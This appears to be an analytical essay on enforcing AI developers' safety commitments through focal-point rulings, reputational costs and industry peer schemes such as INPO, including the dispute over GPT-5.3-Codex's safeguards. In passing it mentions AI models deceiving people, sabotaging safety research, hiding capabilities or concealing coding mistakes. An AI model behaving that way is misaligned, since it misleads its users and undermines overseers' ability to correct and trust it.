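An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides yielding is unstable because either could get 3 instead of 2 by insisting. Both insisting is also unstable because either could get 1 instead of 0 by yielding. If the developer insists and the bank yields, the outcome is stable because the developer would drop from 3 to 2 by yielding and the bank from 1 to 0 by insisting. The reverse case is stable for the same reason. Because there are two stable outcomes, the payoffs alone cannot determine whose reading prevails.

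The developer's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to the bank insisting. On average, insisting is worth 3(1 − *p*) to the developer, and yielding is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. Yielding is better when 2 − *p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one half.

Say the developer first puts *p* at 0.4. Insisting is worth 1.8 and yielding 1.6, so it insists. Then an arbitrator whom both sides take seriously publishes a ruling for the bank. The developer expects the ruling to make the bank more likely to insist, so it raises *p* to 0.8. Insisting is now worth 0.6 and yielding 1.2, so the developer yields, although its payoffs are the same as before and nobody can force it to comply. The bank reasons in the same way and insists because it expects the developer to yield.

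This works only if each side knows that the other has seen the ruling and takes it seriously. A confidential opinion to the developer would not change *p*, and neither would a public one that the developer expected the bank to disregard. McAdams and Janice Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, acknowledge that the opposite reasoning is also possible, because the winner may suspect that the loser will ignore the ruling. They therefore treat the effect of a ruling as a question for experiments.

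The developer and the bank both have a reason to accept an arbitrator before they know who will win. If each insists half the time, the deal collapses in a quarter of disputes and each side's average payoff is 1.5. If they always follow an arbitrator who favours each of them equally often, the average is 2. But once the arbitrator has ruled, the loser gets only 1 and may wish it had never agreed. A developer is therefore more likely to accept an outside judge when it writes its safety framework than after someone has accused it of a breach.

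A ruling has no effect if one payoff changes. If the developer has a queue of customers willing to buy on its terms, it loses nothing when the bank walks away. It then gets 3 by insisting, whatever the bank does, and at most 2 by yielding, so it will insist even if it is certain that the bank will too. The bank still gets 0 from a standoff, so it yields, even if the arbitrator ruled in its favour.

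Most real standoffs fall somewhere between these two cases. If a standoff is worth *s* to the developer, the developer does better by yielding when *p* is above 1/(2 − *s*). This threshold rises with *s*, so a ruling has to be more convincing when a standoff is less harmful to the developer. At *s* = 0 the threshold is the original one half. At *s* = 0.5 the developer must think the bank more than two-thirds likely to insist, and once *s* reaches 1, even certainty is not enough.

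### Laboratory tests

McAdams and Nadler recruited 103 undergraduates for a game with the same structure as the original bank dispute. In each round, two anonymous students simultaneously chose either an aggressive or a passive move. If both were passive, each earned $1. If only one was aggressive, that student earned $2 and the other got nothing. If both were aggressive, each lost $1. The students played about nine rounds and never faced the same opponent twice.

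One group played without any message. For a second group, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round, and it pointed to one of the two stable outcomes. In the other two groups, a student leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The researchers chose leaders by lot in one of these groups and by highest score in a quiz about a recent election in the other. They told the players they could ignore the message.

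Student players made the recommended move 65% of the time when a spinner chose it, 74% when a leader drawn by lot did and 76% when a quiz winner did. Without a message, they happened to make the corresponding move 51% of the time. The spinner knew nothing about the dispute and had no authority, so its effect is good evidence that publicly singling out an outcome can change behaviour by itself. The quiz winners' effect was significantly larger than the spinner's, but not significantly different from that of leaders drawn by lot. Messages telling a player to be aggressive shifted behaviour about as much as messages telling a player to back down. Afterwards, the players judged it especially unfair when an opponent had played aggressively against the recommendation.

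The game did not mention law, and a standoff was always the worst outcome for both players. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) used imaginary disputes to test the effect of a legal rule, and what happens when a standoff is not the worst outcome. In the first dispute, 361 online volunteers imagined that a thief had taken their kitten and that Morgan had bought it without knowing it was stolen. The volunteer and Morgan each had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing the other's choice. Some volunteers learned that an old court case favoured Morgan, and the rest learned that no court had ever decided the point. All of them knew that the police would not act and that a lawsuit would cost too much.

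The researchers also varied the outcome if both sides insisted. In one version the cat went to a distant shelter that might put it down, the worst result for both. In the other it went to a responsible new owner, so a volunteer was better off insisting whatever Morgan did. A second experiment used the same design with 92 law students, who imagined a contract negotiation that had stalled over the remedy for breach. The legal rule in this experiment was only a default, which the parties could replace by agreement.

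| Dispute | Worst outcome for the participant | Insisted, no rule | Insisted, rule favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Both insist | 44% | 27% |
| Cat | Giving in while Morgan insists | 66% | 64% |
| Contract | No contract | 72% | 42% |
| Contract | A contract with the other side's remedy | 90% | 78% |

In both experiments the rule made a clear difference when a standoff was the worst outcome. The evidence that it makes less difference otherwise is weaker. In the cat dispute, the gap between the two versions could be chance (*p* = 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05), which McAdams and Nadler attribute to the sample size. About a fifth of the people in a pilot study had also misread the second version as one in which they should give in if Morgan insisted, which would have blurred the comparison. In the contract experiment the gap was statistically significant, but the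 sample was only 92 students.

The 97 volunteers who said they had chosen the outcome they thought was deserved hardly responded to the rule, and even the danger to the cat made little difference to them. Managers who sincerely believe they have read their own policy correctly may be just as hard to influence.

A company can also wait, negotiate or rewrite the clause, whereas both sides in the experiments had to choose once and at the same time. McAdams and Nadler accept that penalties and respect for the law usually matter more than focal points. Nadler (2017) later argued that group identity shapes how people respond to law. If she is right, a developer's staff may care a good deal about who issued a ruling, even though a spinner produced more than half of the effect in the first experiment.

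McAdams and Nadler expect people outside the law, such as leaders of social movements, to create focal points too. A ruling can become a focal point only if both sides want to avoid a standoff, know about the ruling and understand it in the same way, and nothing else has already led them to expect a different outcome. Courts often have an advantage because their decisions get more publicity and people have seen earlier decisions followed. A new AI evaluator has no record of its rulings being followed, so its first rulings are the least likely to settle a dispute.

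### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes it as the company's first launch treated as High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took the precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

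OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. These misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release, and called this a violation of SB 53.

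OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had included this explanation in the system card to clarify the framework. It added that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

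Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. Her account relies on the Midas Project's tracking, so it is not independent support for the allegation. But she also points to page 29 of the system card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, so the company evidently expected the objection. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should therefore have clarified the framework before releasing the model.

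The parties disagreed about both the rule and the facts, the two kinds of disagreement that Ginsburg and McAdams describe. On the rule, they disagreed about whether the clause applies to any model with high cyber risk or only to one that also has long-range autonomy. An outside body could have settled that by choosing a reading. On the facts, they disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If it did, the clause required the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

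An evaluator might not have had a definitive test either, but it could have ruled on how to treat the uncertainty. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability. For autonomy, it accepted proxy tests and expert judgement as enough to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. The two risks differ, so there may be a good reason for treating them differently, but OpenAI alone made the choice that determined whether it had to apply the safeguards.

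The two sides had no judge they both accepted for either question. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a developer releases a model. The Midas Project was the accuser, OpenAI had never agreed to let Calvin, Mowshowitz or Adler judge it, and the Safety Advisory Group belongs to OpenAI. McAdams and Nadler warn that when only the parties to a dispute speak, each may just repeat its own demand, which is roughly what happened. OpenAI's reading also had an early advantage, because the company had published it with the model and released the model on that basis.

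Even a judge that both sides accepted might have achieved little at that point. OpenAI was already selling the model, and the Midas Project had no contract to cancel. Leaving aside the risk of legal action, a standoff brought OpenAI some bad publicity, so the dispute resembles the version of the bank example in which the developer insists whatever the other side does. A ruling before release would have had a better chance of working if OpenAI had promised in advance to wait for it, because ignoring it would then have meant openly breaking a second promise.

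OpenAI held to its reading the following month. In the system card for its next model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, it again tied the danger to long-range autonomy and wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model was capable of such autonomy. It also wrote that it was accelerating work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures for internal use, but it referred to the GPT-5.3-Codex card for a description of that work, so the plan predated the allegation. It had changed its defences against misuse by customers, which were not the safeguards in dispute, for instance by blocking individual high-risk messages instead of moving suspicious users to a weaker model.

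In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has since reworded the clause. If it has, the break-in is a more likely cause than the allegation OpenAI had rejected five months earlier.

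## Publicity and lost business compared with fines

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could hold to its own reading because a standoff brought it little more than bad publicity. But bad publicity can lose a firm a lot of money if it drives business away. A firm suffers a reputational loss, separate from any fines or damages, when customers, investors, insurers or staff deal with it on worse terms than before, for instance because customers buy less or lenders charge more. The average reputational loss was several times the average fine among listed companies that British financial regulators sanctioned, but researchers could hardly detect any reputational loss among American polluters.

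### The expected cost of a breach

A firm that is tempted to break a safety promise can estimate what the breach would cost it on average:

expected cost = p(L) × F + p(D) × R

Here p(L) is the probability of a legal penalty, F is the size of that penalty, p(D) is the probability that somebody publishes a finding of breach, and R is the reputational loss the finding would cause.

A hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion is considering skipping a safety test it has promised to run. It estimates a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the maximum under California's SB 53, so the expected fine is $100,000. It also estimates a 50% chance that an evaluator will publish a finding, which it expects would cost it 0.1% of its revenue, or $40 million, in lost business from customers. The expected loss from publicity is therefore $20 million, 200 times the expected fine.

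If customers do not react, R is zero and the expected cost falls to $0.1 million. Suppose that skipping the test saves the developer $5 million by bringing the release forward. The developer then breaks even if the finding would cost it $9.8 million in lost business, about 0.025% of revenue. If it would lose 0.1% of revenue, skipping the test loses money. Its decision therefore depends almost entirely on how customers would respond, and doubling the fine would hardly affect it.

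The example overstates the damage by counting lost revenue, because a developer with fewer customers also spends less on computing. However, a loss that lasts for years would be larger than the example assumes. R should also include only the harm that the finding adds to what the incident itself did to the firm's reputation. Finally, the developer can lower p(D) by staying silent about a lapse or limiting what evaluators see, and it has more reason to do so the more a finding would cost.

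### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Researchers usually estimate R for listed companies from share prices, in what they call an event study. They first work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then measure how far the shares departed from that pattern when the bad news came out:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The two constants, α and β, come from the company's earlier share prices. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%, the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they fall by 1% instead, the abnormal return is −1.6%. The researchers then subtract the fine and any compensation and treat the rest of the fall as the reputational loss.

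This is hard to do well when news comes out in stages, as it typically does in the United States. A newspaper reports a rumour, the regulator confirms an investigation, and the fine and lawsuits follow, sometimes years later. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided the problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated British finance, and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors in Britain also rarely sued over such misconduct, so expected damages had little effect on the share price.

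Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements. They kept only those about listed companies or their subsidiaries, and removed cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or something else could have moved the share price. This left 40 cases. In 26, the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, meaning people who did not trade with it. The Royal Bank of Scotland, for instance, paid a £750,000 fine for breaking rules against money laundering, a breach that did no direct harm to its depositors.

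The table gives the averages over three days, starting the day before the announcement, as a percentage of each firm's market value.

| Victims | Cases | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

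Firms that had harmed third parties paid higher fines on average, yet their shares rose slightly, though the rise could easily be chance. Armour and colleagues explain the difference by what investors expect customers to do. Customers who learn that a firm has cheated people like them will buy less or demand better terms, but they can carry on as before if it has cheated strangers.

According to the paper's summary, reputational losses were nearly nine times fines. The averages roughly match that figure for fines alone, but the loss was about five times the fine and compensation combined. The loss does not seem to come from firms having to give up a profitable practice, because shares fell no further after clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than after lapses such as failing to protect customers' data. The study had only 14 third-party cases, though, so it could have missed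 a modest loss in those cases.

The size of the payment did not predict the reputational loss. Investors seem to have responded to what they learned about the firm rather than to the amount it had to pay, so a finding without a fine might also hurt a firm. But a regulator or stock exchange with the power to impose fines made every one of these findings, and only two of the 40 firms, Environmental Recycling Technologies and Subsea Resources, paid nothing. The London Stock Exchange censured both for delays in telling the market relevant information. Two small companies are too few to show what censure does by itself.

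Pollution is a good test of the same idea, because the people it harms are often not the polluter's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a statistically significant amount of market value. But the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. Apparently, shareholders were pricing in fines and clean-up costs and expected little lost business.

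According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. The researchers could document fines for only 148 violations, so they compared losses with penalties for less than a third of the cases. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases, and again there was no significant reputational penalty on average.

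In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should penalise firms much more heavily for harming third parties than for harming customers. Eric Wehrly, who worked on both pollution studies, gives the reasoning in a summary of his research. In the economic theory of penalties, the total penalty a firm expects should equal the harm its conduct does to society, so if the reputational penalty is small, the legal penalty has to make up the difference.

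Suppose that the hypothetical developer exposes outsiders to an expected harm of $50 million by skipping the test, and that customers would not react to a finding. If the chance of a legal penalty is 10%, the fine would have to be $500 million for the expected penalty to equal that harm. A $1 million fine is one five-hundredth of the required amount.

### Censure without a fine

China's stock exchanges provide the closest thing to a test of public criticism without other penalties. The exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen publicly criticise listed companies. *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market* (Liebman and Milhaupt, 2008) counts 258 criticisms of 205 companies between 2001 and 2006, most often for failing to disclose an important event in time. The exchanges rarely if ever imposed fines, and shareholders could not base a lawsuit on a criticism. The government's securities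 regulator punished the same or related conduct in only 30 cases.

Liebman and Milhaupt ran an event study on the more serious cases and also conducted interviews. Over three days, shares fell by an abnormal 2.1% after a criticism in Shanghai and 1.0% after one in Shenzhen. Over five days, the Shanghai fall was 2.7%, and the Shenzhen effect was no longer statistically significant.

Liebman and Milhaupt also measured how share prices reacted when companies first disclosed the misconduct, on average about six weeks before the criticism in Shanghai and nine weeks before it in Shenzhen. Shares on both exchanges fell by around 3.7%. The market reacted less strongly to the later criticism, but it did react, even though the facts were already public. An event study of a single announcement would combine these two separate effects. The exchanges may also be responsible for some of the first fall,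 because Liebman and Milhaupt think the threat of criticism almost certainly prompted some of the disclosures.

Companies tried to avoid criticism. In 2005 the Shanghai exchange criticised 18 companies and dropped proceedings against about ten more after telling them that it intended to criticise them. Some had probably made good arguments and others had used their connections. One chief executive who was waiting for a decision said, "It will harm my reputation; this looks very bad."

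These companies stood to lose more than their reputation. Under rules that the securities regulator introduced in 2002 and tightened in 2006, a company could not sell new shares to the public for a year after a criticism. The exchanges also passed the information to the central bank, and a criticism could worsen the terms of a company's loans. Liebman and Milhaupt could not separate these effects from the loss of trust. They thought the criticisms had become a "focal point" around which other institutions built their own responses. No such rules apply when an evaluator criticises an AI developer, unless investors, lenders or governments adopt them.

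The exchanges also belonged to a state-controlled system. A lawyer told Liebman and Milhaupt that investors think misconduct is "no big deal unless the government cares". If so, investors learned from a criticism that officials were interested in the company. Private companies received 58% of the criticisms for major misconduct, although exchange officials estimated that they made up only about 40% of listed companies. Some investors may therefore have read a criticism as a sign of weak political connections. Liebman and Milhaupt doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the exchanges also criticised well-known state companies, including China Eastern Airlines.

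A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to behave better, but it does not show that they did. About a fifth of the criticised companies were criticised again within the six years, and Liebman and Milhaupt lacked the company records to tell whether the others had reformed. In *The effects of reputational sanctions on culpable firms*, Huang and Zhang (2023) studied both conduct and share prices under the same sanction from 2013 to 2018. They found no strong deterrent effect on the criticised firms' behaviour, and called public criticism a "weak, if not ineffective" instrument.

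Their share-price results help to explain why. Shares again fell on average, but the fall was significant only for private firms and for firms that relied on outside finance. It was not significant where the company had already disclosed its own misconduct. In the earlier study, by contrast, a criticism still moved prices weeks after the company's disclosure. Investors may have become better at judging disclosures for themselves, or the two samples may contain different kinds of misconduct.

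Punishing companies that confess first can discourage candour, so it would be useful if they really did suffer less in the market. The chief executive whom Liebman and Milhaupt interviewed said that her new management team had uncovered and disclosed its predecessors' failures, and now faced criticism for them. "If [the exchange] punishes us, others will be encouraged to cover up," she said. She had an interest in saying this, but an AI developer that reports its own lapse could make the same complaint.

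### How publicity affects other firms

The share-price studies measure what a criticised firm loses, but publicity may be more valuable for its effect on firms that nobody has criticised yet. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace safety rules. After a press release named a workplace that had broken the rules, other workplaces nearby broke fewer of them.

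OSHA had issued such releases for years, but its regional offices followed different policies. In April 2009, for example, it announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and gave details such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. The following month, OSHA's headquarters told seven of its ten regions to issue a release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, and the other three whenever they reached $45,000. It did not make these thresholds public.

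In the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson explained how the thresholds separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but OSHA will usually publicise only the larger penalty. If workplaces near the one fined $41,000 improve more than those near the one fined $39,000, the extra $2,000 is unlikely to be the reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is much stronger than comparing publicised offenders with everyone else, because the publicised offenders were worse to begin with.

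A press release about one workplace's safety violations led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The effect faded with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Earlier research found that OSHA inspections reduced violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Publicity about a neighbour's violations therefore seems to have improved a workplace's compliance at least as much, on average, as an inspection of that workplace.

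Johnson could observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA later inspected. This would distort the result if publicity affected which workplaces OSHA inspected, a problem Johnson addresses in the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*. Evidence on injuries helps with this problem because OSHA inspects after very serious accidents whatever the employer's record. These inspections also became less common near workplaces whose penalties were just above the threshold.

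In the published paper, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The difference suggests that the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Even by the lower estimate, press releases would be an efficient tool for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

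Johnson's evidence on why employers responded is especially relevant to findings that carry no penalty. Johnson found that compliance improved substantially after a press release where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but found no improvement where unions were weak. This suggests that managers feared workers would use the information, for example to demand safer conditions or higher pay. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects where local newspapers were strong. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association notes that declining unions and struggling local papers may now make such releases less effective.

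OSHA's releases publicised violations of the law and the penalties the agency had imposed, and any employer who read one knew that OSHA could inspect them next. Johnson acknowledges that a release could work by making managers expect more enforcement. The difference between places with strong and weak unions is evidence against this as the main explanation, since OSHA could fine employers in both, but the threat of a fine may still have made workers' demands harder to refuse.

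There is also some evidence that firms respond less when there is no fine. Johnson cites a study by Shimshack and Ward (2005), which found that US Environmental Protection Agency inspections substantially reduced violations across the state when they ended in a fine, but had no detectable effect when they didn't. Many of the inspections without a fine may have found little wrong or received no publicity, so they are a poor match for a published finding of breach. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI evaluator's report would work as well as an OSHA press release.

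### Who could make an AI developer pay

None of these studies covers AI developers, but the difference between customers and third parties applies to them too. Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover dangers to the public, such as a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A company that uses the model to draft contracts is no more likely to be a victim than one that doesn't. If the developer skips a test for such a danger, its customers get the same product, perhaps sooner, and have little reason to leave. R may therefore be close to zero for the promises that protect the most people.

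#### Purchasers

Some broken promises do threaten customers. The safeguards in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex were meant partly to stop a model from deceiving people. A software company has good reason to worry that a coding agent might conceal its mistakes, because the company would be left with faulty code. It has much less reason to worry that the agent might sabotage OpenAI's safety research. An evaluator who finds such a safeguard missing could therefore make purchasers care more by explaining what might go wrong in their own systems. There may be no comparable risk to explain to them when the broken promise concerns biological weapons.

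A purchaser can also give itself a stake by contract, as the bank in the earlier example did by requiring the developer to follow its safety framework. Breaching the framework then also breaches the bank's contract, even if the danger is to somebody else. But a company has to want such a clause enough to give up something else for it, such as a lower price. Public bodies have a better reason to ask for one, because they buy on behalf of the people who would be harmed.

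Customers sometimes punish a firm for harming outsiders. Johnson cites research showing that BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the sea. People could see that disaster on the news, whereas a finding that an AI developer skipped a test may come when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Drivers can also switch filling stations easily, but a business that has built its software around one company's model may need months to move, and may find that the alternative supplier has broken promises too.

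Such a reaction would be difficult to detect in a developer's total sales, because revenue can rise in a fast-growing market even while the developer loses some customers because of a finding. A better test would compare the renewal rate for contracts due for renewal soon after the finding with the rate at a similar developer that had received no finding.

#### Insurers

A liability insurer differs from a developer's other business partners because it may have to pay if the developer's model injures a third party and a court awards damages. A credible finding that the developer ignores its own safeguards should make claims look more likely, so the insurer has a reason to raise the premium or demand fixes before it renews the policy. Insurers of American nuclear plants have used safety ratings this way.

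This route still depends on the law, because an insurer has nothing to pay if courts do not hold the developer liable. It also works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a policy covers damages up to $100 million. The insurer will care about a breach that makes a $100 million accident more likely, but it loses no more if the accident costs $10 billion, so its premium would reflect only 1% of that larger harm. If a policy excludes catastrophes, the insurer has no reason to price them.

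#### Recruits and staff

Johnson's results suggest that employees are the most promising group, but OSHA's releases concerned dangers to the workers themselves. A badly tested model puts an AI researcher in no more danger than the general public. Conscience or professional pride might still motivate the researcher, but these vary a good deal from person to person.

The public letter that more than 200 researchers signed in September 2026 shows that a fair number of people in the field care about outside scrutiny, but it is not evidence that any of them has turned down a job or asked for higher pay because of a finding. One researcher's objection would also put less pressure on a developer than a union's would, unless the researcher had skills that the developer could not easily replace.

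A developer that loses staff over a finding may also behave worse afterwards. The people most likely to leave are those who took the promise seriously and would have pressed managers to keep it. Losing them would count towards R, but the remaining staff might resist the next breach less. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, though not in response to a finding of breach. If their former colleagues are as afraid as the three say, the staff have less of the power that seems to have made OSHA's releases work.

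#### Investors and share offerings

Huang and Zhang's results suggest that a company is more vulnerable to criticism when it needs outside money. A developer that must raise capital for its next generation of models is in that position. If a finding were published shortly before a share offering, investors could use it to ask for a lower price or better safeguards. After the sale, the developer could wait for the attention to pass.

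Investors will use this opportunity only if they expect the breach to cost them money. A finding may lead them to expect lawsuits, a delayed release or a serious accident, any of which would reduce the value of their shares. Otherwise, they have no financial reason to object, and some may prefer a developer that saves time by skipping tests. In the British study, shareholders did not value firms less when their misconduct had harmed only outsiders.

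Investors in a large, diversified company have still less reason to react. Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses were proportionally smaller for bigger firms, though this result did not hold in all their checks. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a finding about one of their AI models would have to alarm people well beyond its users to affect the share price much.

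## Enforcement by industry peers

A firm's competitors may care more about a finding than its customers or investors do. If one nuclear plant has a serious accident, voters and regulators may turn against all of them, so each operator has a financial interest in how the others behave. Several trade associations have tried to use this interest to enforce safety standards. The table compares schemes in American nuclear power, American chemicals and British medicines, which use findings in very different ways.

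| Scheme | Who assesses a member | Who learns the result | Heaviest step the scheme can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Visiting inspectors, some from other plants | The company, other chief executives and the insurer | Taking the matter to the company's directors and the regulator |
| Responsible Care (chemicals), as it began | The company itself | The trade association | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 |
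| Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority | The authority, then an appeal board | The public | Suspension or expulsion from the trade association |

### Private ratings in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) reports that shares in electric utilities fell across the industry, and that by 2008 regulators had not approved another new American plant. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said the accident had taught the utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," a remark Barnett and King take from Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*.

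The Price-Anderson Act also requires all nuclear operators to contribute to the damages if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says they effectively insure each other.

INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and writes up findings with recommendations. In the 1980s, the team presented the results to the company's chief executive, and INPO gave the plant an overall rating, with 5 as the worst. Plants with poor ratings got extra visits to check their progress.

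INPO does not publish these results. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the plant evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits this private scrutiny, rather than fines or public embarrassment, with making the system work. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the outlet that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired ones.

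The public cannot read a confidential rating, so it is not a finding of breach as defined earlier. It can still have consequences, because its few readers, including the insurer, have money at stake. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

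#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much private pressure can achieve when a company resists it. The evidence is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to a committee of directors at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter with a reply to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

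According to Pate, INPO's evaluators found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, standards and accountability. They returned early, in December 1985, and INPO rated the plant 5. The managers were so defensive about the results that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. Pate also met him privately in April 1986. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to 4. By then, the company had produced two improvement plans and reorganised its nuclear management.

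Nevertheless, the control-room operators were sleeping on shift. In late 1986 the company had brought in six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, to no effect, and then went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Staff later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and said that everyone in it had once been asleep at the same time.

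INPO had therefore been warning the company for more than two years without fixing the problem. Its criticism may have helped indirectly, since the company hired the engineers while both INPO and the NRC were complaining about the operators. But the NRC, unlike INPO, could close the plant. Under its order, neither reactor could restart until the company submitted a detailed plan for running them safely, according to a later NRC record.

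Even the shutdown did not immediately change the executives' minds. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave them what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" in September 1987. Pate wrote that the company's chief operating officer afterwards called the meeting one of the necessary hurdles. INPO re-evaluated the plant that month and put it back in the lowest category. In December the company refused to let INPO read its interviews with staff, and gave way only after Pate telephoned and insisted.

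In a letter of January 1988, Pate blamed head office. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but "no one in the corporate organization appears to have been held accountable". He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Each had some power that INPO lacked. For example, the directors could replace the executives, and the NRC could keep the plant closed.

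The insurer had required copies of INPO's evaluations since 1984, so it presumably knew about the poor ratings well before the shutdown. Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer in those years. An insurer may have this information and still not act on it, at least before an accident.

Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He accepted that management was responsible and reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for a senior executive to lead its nuclear work. Pate had already discussed the plan to bring in one outsider and considered it insufficient, so his letter cannot have prompted the search. Earlier pressure from INPO may have prompted it, but so may pressure from the NRC, and by then the plant had been closed for ten months.

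*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) says that INPO twice gave its assessments to the NRC, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. If that case was Peach Bottom, Pate's chronology contradicts this account, because the NRC had closed the plant nine months before he asked the company to share his letter.

#### How well INPO works overall

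Peach Bottom may make INPO look less effective than it is, because when a private warning works, the plant improves and no letter ends up in a regulator's files. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These gains also save money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told E&E News, which published Camacho's article, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

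INPO's share of the improvement is hard to estimate because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. Place himself gave the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO membership may not remain universal as new companies enter the industry. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, and two others indicated that they might join. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the benefits and tend to regard INPO as more red tape. An accident at a newcomer's reactor could still hurt every established operator.

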